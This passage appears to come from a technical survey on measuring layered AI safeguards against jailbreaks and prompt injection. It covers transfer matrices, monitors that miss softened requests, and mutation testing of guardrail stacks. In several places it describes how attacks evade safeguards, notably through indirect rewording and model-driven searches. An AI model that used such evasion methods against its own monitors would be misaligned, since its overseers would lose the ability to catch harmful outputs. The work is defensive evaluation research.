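The safeguards' marginal contributions also don't add up to the number of requests the stack stops. Removing WildGuard would allow 5 breaches, but removing InternVL3's own refusals would allow none, because WildGuard blocks every plain request. The marginal contributions therefore total 5, although the stack stops all 100 requests. This is the over-determination described earlier, and it means that a safeguard may have a low marginal contribution because another safeguard blocks the same requests.

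A redundant guardrail can still be worth having, because the model behind it may change. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for systems in which several AI models pass information to one another. Its guardrail checks the text at each handoff, and the paper tests it against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a search result. In one group of tests, the guardrail blocked all 90 attacks for both a Llama model and a Qwen model. Without it, the Llama model followed none of the 90 attacks and the Qwen model followed 6.

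Hossain and colleagues describe protection that comes from a model or cloud provider as "borrowed safety", because an application can lose it by switching supplier. Without the added guardrail, GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure service followed none of the 90 attacks, but Azure's filter had stopped 54 of them. A company that moved the same application elsewhere might lose that filter without noticing. It is unclear how much the added guardrail would then help, since it compares text with a list of attack phrases and did little against reworded attacks. Even with the guardrail on, reworded attacks succeeded at least 57% of the time on the Llama, Qwen and GPT-5 models.

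A guardrail can also appear to make a model more vulnerable. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate safety-critical control rooms, tested the same set of guardrails with two models. In one configuration, turning the guardrails on was followed by a 16.7-point fall in attack success for GPT-5.4-mini and a 9.8-point rise for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper suggests that the guardrails recognize only structured outputs, such as formal action requests, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often expressed harmful steps in ordinary prose. That would explain why the guardrails didn't help Claude Haiku 4.5, but not why attacks on it succeeded more often. A guardrail's benefit with one model is therefore a poor predictor of its benefit with another. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue more generally that a safeguard's measured strength is specific to the combination of stack, attacker and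 model.

Counting every harmless prompt that a guardrail blocks would overstate the inconvenience it adds, just as counting every harmful one overstates its protection, because the model would have refused some of these prompts anyway. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) found that, among harmless prompts, a guardrail disproportionately blocked those the model would have refused on its own. Without a guardrail, InternVL3 refused 53% of the harmless prompts in that study.

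### Requests the model would have answered

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guardrails and models tend to stop the same requests. The number of requests a guardrail blocks is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the model's own refusals.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared each at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt). One version kept the original wording, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models, one of them also the main rewriter, checked that the request had not changed. Human annotators reviewed all three versions of 100 requests and agreed that they asked for the same thing in at least 97% of cases. They usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit, but were less consistent in telling direct from blunt.

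The main target was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which received each version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, not the softened one, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

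Karne then tested seven systems that check requests, which Karne calls monitors. Four were guardrails that read the text. The other three read Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, so only someone who runs the model can use them. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts.

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags. The table gives recall on the indirect versions, grouped by how Gemma responded to them. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests each monitor missed in a form that Gemma answered.

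| Monitor | Reads | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 321 |

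Every monitor had higher recall on the requests Gemma refused than on those it didn't refuse. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its verdicts changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

The monitors may have flagged a smaller share of the answered requests because those requests were milder. Karne checked this by harm category and found that the four text guardrails, taken together, had higher recall on refused requests in all eight categories, but severity can still vary within a category. The 344 requests are better evidence because each is compared with a softer-worded version of itself. The softer wording led Gemma to answer the request and made the monitors less likely to flag it.

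The pattern was similar with Qwen3-32B as the target, except that gpt-oss-safeguard's gap on indirect requests disappeared. Qwen3-32B answered 470 requests only when they were worded more softly, and the best text guardrail missed 195 of them.

Recall on blunt requests overstates how much a guardrail adds to the model's own refusals. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 609 of the 647 blunt versions (94%), but Gemma would have answered only about 6 of those. It flagged only about 94 of the indirect versions, and Gemma would have answered about 14 of them. A buyer who saw only the recall on blunt requests would not know that the guardrail stopped more answers on the indirect versions, where it flagged far fewer requests.

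The same problem affects comparisons between guardrails in front of one model. In the next table, guardrails A and B are hypothetical and show the extremes. The other two rows are calculated from Karne's rounded results for indirect requests.

| Guardrail | Requests blocked, of 647 | Gemma would have refused | Gemma would have answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 307 | 307 | 0 |
| B (invented) | 307 | 0 | 307 |
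| Attention probe | 293 | 218 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard | 257 | 169 | 88 |

A and B block the same number of requests, but A prevents no answers, while B stops 307 requests that Gemma would have answered. Among the real monitors, the attention probe blocks more requests than Qwen3Guard but prevents fewer answers. Even the last column only approximates harm prevented, because it counts a request once whether Gemma would answer it in one of eight attempts or every time.

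An operator who ranks guardrails by their logs of blocked requests can therefore get the order wrong. The operator needs to replay the blocked requests to the unprotected model and see which ones it answers. Karne's method does this with a few thousand model responses and an automated judge. An outside tester can't do it, because the provider's guardrail would block those same requests.

### Adding monitors or retraining one

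Adding a second monitor helped little. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair reduced misses among the 344 requests from 153 to 108, but it also raised false alarms on 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held each pair to a total false-alarm rate of 1%, no pair that blocked on either monitor's verdict beat the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for one pair out of 21, with 133 misses. All seven monitors combined missed 184, more than the best one alone.

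Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so soft wording gets past all of them. To test this, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activations to resemble those produced by blunter text, leaving the request itself unchanged. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. This is strong evidence for one guardrail, though Karne describes it as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

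Retraining worked better. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested them on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 in indirect form. Karne again set each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
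| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| The same, with harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with harmless requests containing alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The guardrail learned to treat indirect wording as harmful because only the harmful training examples used it. Adding harmless examples at the same three levels nearly removed that side effect. But on questions like how to "kill" a computer process (last column), even the final version raised about twelve times as many false alarms as the original. It also detected fewer requests disguised by persuasion than the version in the row above.

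Karne tried adding 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training set in the second row, but recall on answered requests fell to 4%. The added requests are worded indirectly, so the guardrail seems to have learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

As with Anthropic's new classifier, a successful repair doesn't show that the guardrail was at fault. Training Gemma to refuse indirect requests, which Karne did not try, might have fixed the same problem. The tests also used only single English prompts, and no attacker adapted to the new guardrail.

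### What "without the guardrail" means

Removing WildGuard is well defined because every prompt then goes straight to the model, as if WildGuard had labeled them all safe. In other stacks, an earlier safeguard's verdict determines which inputs reach a later one. If the earlier safeguard is removed, the result depends on how the tester handles the inputs that safeguard would have judged.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured the difference on BARBICAN, a gateway their own group built to screen an AI agent's calls to outside tools. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator. In a test of 25,000 prompts, the arbitrator received 7,453 and judged 6,111 of them malicious. The gateway blocked all 6,111.

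Those 6,111 blocks are weak evidence about the arbitrator, because the gateway blocks almost everything that reaches this stage, whatever the arbitrator decides. Of the 1,342 inputs the arbitrator judged harmless, the gateway blocked 1,330 as a precaution and let through 12.

When the researchers switched the arbitrator off, between 12 and 674 of the gateway's decisions changed, depending on how they defined "off". They then left the stage in place but replaced its answer with a fixed verdict, making it a mutant as defined earlier. This test showed that the arbitrator's verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. All 152 inputs were attacks, so a stage that called everything malicious would have done as well as a perfect classifier.

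Replacing a component's verdict with a fixed one isolates the effect of its decisions, while switching the component off also changes the route that inputs take. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 published layered defenses against prompt injection. Sixteen were tested by removing or isolating parts to measure what they contributed, and none were tested with a fixed verdict.

The distinction affects what an operator should repair. A wrong setting garbled the text the arbitrator read, but correcting it barely changed the gateway's results. Replacing the arbitrator with a much stronger classifier also made little difference.

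## Whether an attack aimed at one safeguard isolates it

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju assumed that a targeted attack gets past its target and leaves the other safeguards unaffected. Testing that assumption requires a system whose safeguards can also be run one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed built one for a study they published in August 2026 and revised in November. They put seven safeguards around small open models, developed a separate attack against each safeguard, and tried every attack on every safeguard.

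### Seven safeguards and eight searches

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing text that a language model finds very improbable |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with statistically unusual word fragments |
| Early probe | Reads the protected model's activations at an early layer and blocks prompts that look harmful |
| Middle probe | Does the same at a middle layer |
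| Guard model | A separate language model that classifies prompts and responses |
| Priming prompt | Adds text that inclines the model to refuse, but blocks nothing itself |
| Aggregator | Gives the model several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, whether that is to refuse or to answer |

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with weak safety training. The other target was Llama-2-7b-chat, also from 2023, which refuses much more readily. The tests covered 100 harmful behaviors that an attacker might want from the model.

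For each behavior, seven automated searches each adapted a prompt to a different safeguard, and an eighth targeted the unprotected model. The researchers ran every search three times with different random seeds, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

On Vicuna, 74% of attempts succeeded with no safeguard present. The success rate fell to 3% with the guard model in place and to 65% with the aggregator. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference, with success rates between 72% and 75%.

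### Three ways of failing together

Researchers often say that two safeguards "fail together" without saying what they measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

- Shared vulnerability by behavior: attacks developed separately against each safeguard succeed on the same behaviors.
- Shared failure on the same prompt: one prompt gets past both safeguards.
- Breaches of the assembled stack: an attack developed against all the safeguards at once succeeds.

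In the earlier formula for two correlated safeguards, ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same prompt. We can't estimate ρ from separate attacks on each safeguard, because those attacks use different prompts.

### The transfer matrix

To measure failure on the same prompt, the researchers took the 100 final prompts from each search in one replicate and ran all 800 against each safeguard alone and against the unprotected model. The resulting transfer matrix gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer. Each row is a set of prompts, named after the safeguard its search targeted, and each column is the safeguard in place. Bold marks the results for prompts run against the safeguard they targeted.

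| Attack built against | Likelihood filter | Early probe | Anomaly filter | Middle probe | Priming prompt | Aggregator | Guard model | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | **68** | 68 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 58 | 2 | 68 |
| Early probe | 73 | **73** | 72 | 72 | 72 | 62 | 0 | 73 |
| Anomaly filter | 73 | 73 | **73** | 72 | 71 | 54 | 1 | 73 |
| Middle probe | 73 | 73 | 73 | **73** | 72 | 49 | 2 | 73 |
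| Priming prompt | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | **79** | 64 | 1 | 73 |
| Aggregator | 74 | 74 | 74 | 59 | 61 | **60** | 1 | 74 |
| Guard model | 78 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 55 | **3** | 78 |
| No safeguard | 76 | 76 | 74 | 75 | 68 | 54 | 1 | **76** |

The bold figures barely stand out from the rest of their columns, whereas they would stand out if each attack isolated its target. The safeguard in place explains 97.7% of the variance in the matrix, and the safeguard the attack was built against explains 0.7%.

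Much of that contrast comes from the guard model, whose column is close to zero for every attack. Without the guard model, the safeguard in place explains 66.7% of the variance and the attack's intended target explains 8.5%. Most of the remaining difference between columns comes from the aggregator.

Attacks had an average advantage of 2.2 percentage points on their own targets, again excluding the guard model. The advantage was largest for the priming prompt, at 9 points. It was negative for the likelihood filter, where the attack built against that filter did worse than all seven other attacks.

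### Safeguards with nothing to defeat

The last column suggests that the figures throughout the matrix are similar because several safeguards blocked few or no prompts, although such similarity would normally be a sign that attacks transfer easily from one safeguard to another. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so their figures match those for no safeguard in every row. The anomaly filter blocked 7 and the middle probe 30, while the guard model blocked 786.

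Four of the seven were therefore pass-through safeguards, or nearly so, on these prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the searches could not adapt to anything specific to those safeguards. The likelihood filter's failures correlate perfectly with the early probe's, but the last column shows that both correlate just as perfectly with the results when there is no safeguard. Without that column, the two safeguards would have seemed to share a blind spot.

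This explanation is less complete for the middle probe, which blocked 89 of the 100 behaviors when they were requested in plain words. It let through nearly all of the prompts developed against the unprotected model, even though they were not designed to evade it. The probe was a pass-through safeguard here because every attack happened to defeat it. A tester trying to isolate another safeguard would face the spillover problem described earlier.

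Aiming at one safeguard can also make an attack easier for another safeguard to block. The prompts built against the aggregator succeeded 74% of the time on the unprotected model, but only 59% with the middle probe in place and 61% with the priming prompt. No other set of prompts had its success rate fall nearly as much with the middle probe.

Producing the no-safeguard column requires running the same prompts on the bare model, which an operator can do but an outsider can't. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an attack defeated a safeguard or the safeguard would never have stopped it.

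### Pass rates estimated from the matrix

The matrix can also be used to test the division method, which estimates the targeted safeguard's pass rate by dividing the success rate of ordinary attacks by that of targeted ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not make this calculation. In the next table, the ordinary attack is the one developed against the unprotected model. The actual pass rate is that attack's success rate with the safeguard in place divided by 76%, its success rate without the safeguard.

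| Safeguard | Ordinary attack | Targeted attack | Estimated pass rate | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 76% | 68% | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Early probe | 76% | 73% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 73% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Middle probe | 75% | 73% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Priming prompt | 68% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Aggregator | 54% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Guard model | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.01 |

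The method correctly finds that the first four safeguards do almost nothing, but it fails on the guard model, the only strong safeguard in the group. The guard model lets through about 1 in 76 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but the estimate is 1 in 3, because the attack built to defeat it hardly ever did. The estimates also make the aggregator look more lenient than the priming prompt, although it is stricter. With 1 and 3 successes in 100, the guard model's estimate is very imprecise, and an outsider could not tell that it was also far too high.

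The opposite error occurs with Llama 2. The aggregator stopped no ordinary attacks on balance, since they succeeded 15% of the time without it and 17% with it. Attacks built against the aggregator succeeded 53% of the time with it in place. Dividing 17 by 53 gives a pass rate of 0.32, which wrongly suggests that the aggregator stops about two-thirds of ordinary attacks.

The prompts built against the aggregator succeeded 42% of the time on the unprotected model, nearly three times as often as the ordinary prompts. Although the search targeted the aggregator, it produced prompts that were better at getting past the model's own refusals.

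### Correlation with no safeguard present

Two safeguards may fail on the same behaviors for reasons unrelated to either safeguard. To estimate how much agreement to expect from this alone, the researchers compared repeated runs of the same attack on unprotected Vicuna. The runs succeeded on much the same behaviors, with an average correlation of 0.620 between runs.

For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlation by behavior ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the comparison value of 0.620, and the three estimates behind that value differed by more than that, 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that any two of these safeguards share a weakness specific to that pair. They are still far from independent, so multiplying their pass rates would overstate the protection.

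Most of the correlation arises because some behaviors are easier to elicit than others. When the researchers held constant how often each behavior succeeded on the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model that assigns each behavior a difficulty, differences in difficulty account for 83% of the correlation.

Yang found that this share depends heavily on how one measures difficulty. In that study, language models judged whether an AI agent's proposed actions were dangerous. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which safeguards were used to score difficulty and whether sending an action to a human counted as catching it. The data may therefore also not be enough to determine the split between hard cases and shared weaknesses.

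Grading errors add to the uncertainty. An automated grader judged each response on Vicuna five times. Two complete gradings of identical responses had a correlation of 0.926, so the attack's randomness matters more than the grader's. Consistent grades can still be wrong, however. One author labeled 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the grader's labels, and found 494 breaches, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Using the human labels raised success rates by up to 6 points, but still no pair was clearly above the control.

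Grading was hardest for the transfer matrix, where two automated graders agreed on only 66% of a sample of 120 responses. This doesn't affect the conclusion about the pass-through safeguards, because identical responses always received the same label. But grading errors could easily create or hide advantages as small as those the attacks showed on their own targets.

### Assembling the parts

A deployed system runs its safeguards together, so the researchers also attacked whole stacks. They predicted a stack's breach rate by counting the behaviors on which the separate attacks had beaten every safeguard in the stack. They left the guard model out of one stack because it would have stopped nearly everything.

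| Stack | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six, without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

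Attacks breached every stack except the full one significantly more often than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards that testing each safeguard separately can't reveal.

Much of the gap may instead come from the randomness of the attack. The prediction counts a behavior only if several searches all succeeded on it, and a search can fail by chance. With no safeguards, one run succeeds on 74% of behaviors. By the correlation formula, two runs with a correlation of 0.620 would both succeed on only 67%. The method would therefore predict a 7-point benefit from two safeguards that did nothing. The gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. Requiring six searches to succeed would lower the predicted success rate further.

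The paper's first version reported a gap in the other direction. The results of the separate attacks implied a breach rate of 0.19 for the six-safeguard stack, but the direct attack got no prompt past all six. That version used a single run and stricter settings for some safeguards. The anomaly filter alone let through 35% of attacks at its original setting and 64% after the researchers recalibrated it on other data. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

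The evidence for interactions is much better on harmless requests, because it involves no search. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests. With all seven in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. The unprotected model refused 8. On another set of 400 harmless requests, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 90% when tested separately, and the system with all the safeguards refused all but 2.

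The 23 extra refusals probably occur because the priming prompt and the aggregator both change what the model receives, so each can alter the other's effect. No single safeguard accounts for these refusals, so an operator who tested the safeguards separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a procedure that selects promising defenses at each stage of a pipeline, then attacks the combinations directly rather than predicting each combination's performance from its parts. This shows which combination works best, but the result doesn't apply to any single defense in it.

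### A different search, a different weakest safeguard

All the attacks so far came from one kind of search. The researchers repeated the Vicuna tests with a second kind, in which a language model proposed the changes to each prompt. This second search tried a median of 24 candidates per behavior, compared with 720 for the original.

| Safeguard | Success, original search | Success, model-driven search |
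|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The smaller budget probably explains why the model-driven search did worse almost everywhere, but it can't explain why the same search got past the guard model six times as often. Of the 64 attempts in which either search got past the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the model-driven search. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard model recognized the original search's prompts as jailbreaks, while the language model reworded the requests so that they looked harmless.

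They add that the guard model is still useful, since 81% of the model-driven attempts against it failed. But 78% of attempts failed when there was no safeguard. The searches ran separately and ended with different prompts, so the guard model may help more than this comparison suggests, but the figures are little evidence that it does.

The ranking of the seven safeguards depends on which search the tester uses, even though the safeguards and the model behind them stay the same. A tester with only the original search would conclude that the guard model was the strongest safeguard and the priming prompt was worthless, while one with only the model-driven search would think the priming prompt was strongest and the guard model was barely better than nothing.

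The conclusion about pairs held up better. With the model-driven search, repeated attacks on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.296, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.030 above that.

### Stronger models and stronger safeguards

In the replication on Llama 2, the original search beat the unprotected model on only about 15 of 100 behaviors. With so few successes, the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to serve as a control. The full stack let through none of 300 attacks, but it also refused all 100 harmless requests, half of which the unprotected model had refused too. Attacks again breached the six-safeguard stack more often than predicted, succeeding 6.3% of the time against a predicted 1.3%.

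The comparison on shared prompts became more informative. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, so nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. Karne's monitors similarly caught mostly what the model already refused. The anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.520, so it evidently stopped many that would have worked.

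Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works only where safeguards sometimes fail, and that measuring strong ones this way is an unsolved problem. The models they tested have about 7 billion parameters and were three years old when the study appeared. The transfer matrix comes from one replicate on Vicuna, so its variation between runs is unknown. With 100 prompts per cell, a success rate of 70% has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 78%.

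The matrix is weak evidence that targeted attacks can never isolate a safeguard, because four of the seven safeguards had no effect to isolate and the attack on the guard model did not get past it. A fairer test would use several safeguards that each stop a substantial share of attacks, and attacks that reliably get past them.

Newer systems give some reason to expect clearer differences between safeguards. Yang used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, to judge agents' actions alongside a set of fixed rules. Two judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The rate for actions that got past both the rules and one judge was 1.3%, almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates. How a safeguard works did matter in this test, although no attacker was adapting to the judges or the rules.

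*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes defenses built for production use, reports a similar difference. Scores from a probe that read the model's activations correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let through fewer attacks than combining the two classifiers. If different kinds of safeguards do fail on different prompts, an attack could defeat one without defeating the other, but neither study built attacks against each safeguard and tried them on the rest.

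## Judging whether a set of attacks is adequate

In the tests on Vicuna, one kind of search made the guard model look like the strongest safeguard, and another made it look barely better than having no safeguard. The safeguards were the same both times, so an evaluator also needs a way to judge the attacks. Mutation testing, which grades software tests by how many planted faults they detect, offers a way to do this.

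The calculations on the three-safeguard example are again original illustrations.

### Scoring attacks with mutants of the stack

Engineers use adequacy criteria to decide whether a set of tests is thorough enough for its purpose. One of the simplest is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes it as relatively weak, because running a statement once doesn't explore everything it might do. The counterpart for a stack would be the share of safeguards that at least one attack reaches. The 100 ordinary attacks in the example have full coverage, since 15 of them reach the output filter. But a tester still might not notice if the output filter stopped working.

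The mutation score, a stricter measure, is the share of mutants that a test set detects. A set that detects them all is mutation-adequate. The operator makes a mutant of a stack by switching off one safeguard, weakening it or changing its blocking threshold. An attack set detects the mutant if its success rate differs from its rate on the original stack by more than chance would explain. Here the operator uses mutants to evaluate the attacks rather than to rank suspect safeguards.

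"Mutation" has another meaning in research on jailbreaks. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's searches, a mutation replaces, inserts or drops a sentence in the attack prompt. Mutation testing changes the system and keeps the attacks the same.

A test can also detect a mutant for the wrong reason. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a study of automatically written software tests, gives no credit when a mutant merely triggers an unexpected error, because the test didn't check the behavior that changed. Similarly, switching off a filter could break a stack, so that it returns error messages and fewer attacks succeed. Removing a working safeguard should raise the attack success rate, so a fall suggests something else went wrong.

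### How many attacks a detection takes

A standard approximation gives the number of attacks a tester must send to each version of the system. For success rates p on the original and q on the mutant, with independent samples, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

attacks per version ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The squared difference in the denominator makes small changes very expensive to detect.

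| Safeguard removed | Success rate | Attacks per version |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.12 → 0.60 | about 12 |
| Model's own refusal | 0.12 → 0.16 | about 1,200 |
| Output filter | 0.12 → 0.15 | about 2,000 |

The approximation is optimistic for very small samples, so 20 attacks would be safer than 12 for the input filter.

With 100 ordinary attacks per version, the tester can expect to detect only the missing input filter, which gives a mutation score of 1/3. All three removals become detectable with 2,100 attacks of the same kind per version. The larger set scores higher even though its attacks are no more varied or ingenious, so a fair comparison between two attack sets should use the same number of attempts for each.

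Detecting that the output filter has been removed takes fewer attacks if they are chosen to get past the input filter. The removal is hard to detect with ordinary attacks because the input filter stops 80% of them before they reach the output filter. When every attack gets past the input filter, removing the output filter raises the success rate from 0.60 to 0.75, and about 150 attacks per version would be enough to detect that difference.

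Sending the same attacks to both versions also helps, because the tester can look only at the attacks whose outcome changed. Removing the output filter turns 3 attacks in 100 from blocks into breaches and changes none the other way. The exact version of McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, gives a significant result for six changes one way and none the other. Sending about 260 attacks to both versions gives an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes.

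That figure assumes each attack has the same outcome every time. If chance also flips 2% of outcomes in each direction, the number rises to about 600.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but a majority vote can hide real changes. Suppose a mutant raises one attack's chance of success from 20% to 40%. A tester who takes the majority result of three attempts would still record a block about two-thirds of the time. Recording the share of successful attempts instead would preserve the difference.

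Testing many mutants also makes false detections more likely. At the 5% significance level, a tester who tries 20 mutants that change nothing will on average "detect" one of them. A high score from a large collection of mutants is convincing only if the tester corrects for the number of comparisons or reproduces the detections on fresh attacks.

### Mutants that no attack can detect

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program. No test can detect them, and no general procedure can decide whether a given mutant is equivalent. Liu and colleagues point out that these mutants lower the mutation score and so make good tests look deficient.

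Removing a safeguard that never stops anything produces an equivalent mutant. If the example stack had a fourth such safeguard, even an unlimited supply of attacks could reveal only three of the four removals, and the score would be 0.75 because of a fault in the stack rather than in the attacks. This would matter in practice, since four of the seven safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study stopped few or none of the 800 attack prompts.

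However, a mutant that survives one attack set isn't necessarily equivalent. The middle probe in that study stopped few of the attack prompts but stopped 89 of 100 plainly worded requests. Plain requests that the model would answer without the probe could therefore reveal its removal.

Mutation testing usually makes only one change at a time, so it can miss the removal of a safeguard when a redundant one still blocks the same attacks. A stack of three safeguards has only three pairs, so an operator could easily also test removing each pair.

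Some mutants should survive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, changes the agent's instructions, for instance by reordering them or dropping one. A well-designed agent should behave the same when its instructions are reordered, but differently when one is dropped. An attack set is therefore working correctly if it detects when a safety rule is removed but not when it is moved.

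Meta's experience suggests that equivalent mutants are common when a language model writes them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that starts from a written concern, such as a past privacy fault. ACH uses one language model to plant similar faults in the company's code, judge whether each mutant really differs from the original, and write tests to catch the mutants. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter were trivially identical to the original code, while tools that follow fixed rules typically have an equivalence rate of 10% to 15%. ACH judged only 51% of its mutants to be non-equivalent.

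The model was right in 79% of the cases it called equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Foster and colleagues consider the problem relatively unimportant for their purpose of writing new tests. A test that fails on a mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, and they can drop the others. The problem matters more to anyone who wants a score, because every undetected equivalent mutant stays in the denominator.

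Reading the code is little help when the safeguard is a neural network, but an operator can more easily check the logs to see which attacks each guardrail blocked. If a guardrail blocked none of the attacks in a set and never alters prompts or responses, removing it can't change the results for that set, so the operator can skip running the mutant that lacks it. If the guardrail did block some attacks, the operator can replay those attacks with the guardrail removed and see whether any succeed.

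Redundant mutants can instead inflate the score. Suppose an operator makes ten mutants that loosen the input filter, but only one each for the model and the output filter. An attack set that detects only the ten input-filter mutants would score 10/12, or 0.83, despite missing every fault in the other two safeguards. Scoring each safeguard separately would reveal this gap, giving 1 for the input filter and 0 for both the model and the output filter.

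Even with equivalent and redundant mutants removed, a perfect score may not be worth pursuing. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, a study of developers at work, concludes that full mutation adequacy is "neither practical nor desirable", partly because of the effort spent on unproductive mutants. The operator of a safeguard stack could decide in advance how large a weakening would matter and ignore smaller ones.

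### Detecting a fault and locating it

An attack set may detect every mutant without showing which safeguard changed. The next table shows success rates for four mutants and three families of attack. It assumes that the safeguards are independent and that each family always defeats the safeguards it targets and does not affect the others. Loosening the input filter raises its pass rate from 0.20 to 0.30, and weakening the model raises its pass rate from 0.75 to 0.90. Bold marks changes that 300 attacks per version would detect at least 80% of the time.

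| Version of the stack | Ordinary attacks | Attacks past the input filter | Attacks past the model and output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Input filter off | **0.60** | 0.60 | **1.00** |
| Input filter loosened | 0.18 | 0.60 | **0.30** |
| Model's refusal weakened | 0.14 | **0.72** | 0.20 |
| Output filter off | 0.15 | **0.75** | 0.20 |

At least one family detects each mutant, so the mutation score is 4/4. But the last two mutants have the same pattern of detections. If only the second family's success rate rose, a tester would know that something behind the input filter had weakened, but not whether it was the model or the output filter.

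The size of the rise doesn't show which safeguard failed either, because a model weakened to a pass rate of about 0.94 would produce the same 0.75 as the missing output filter.

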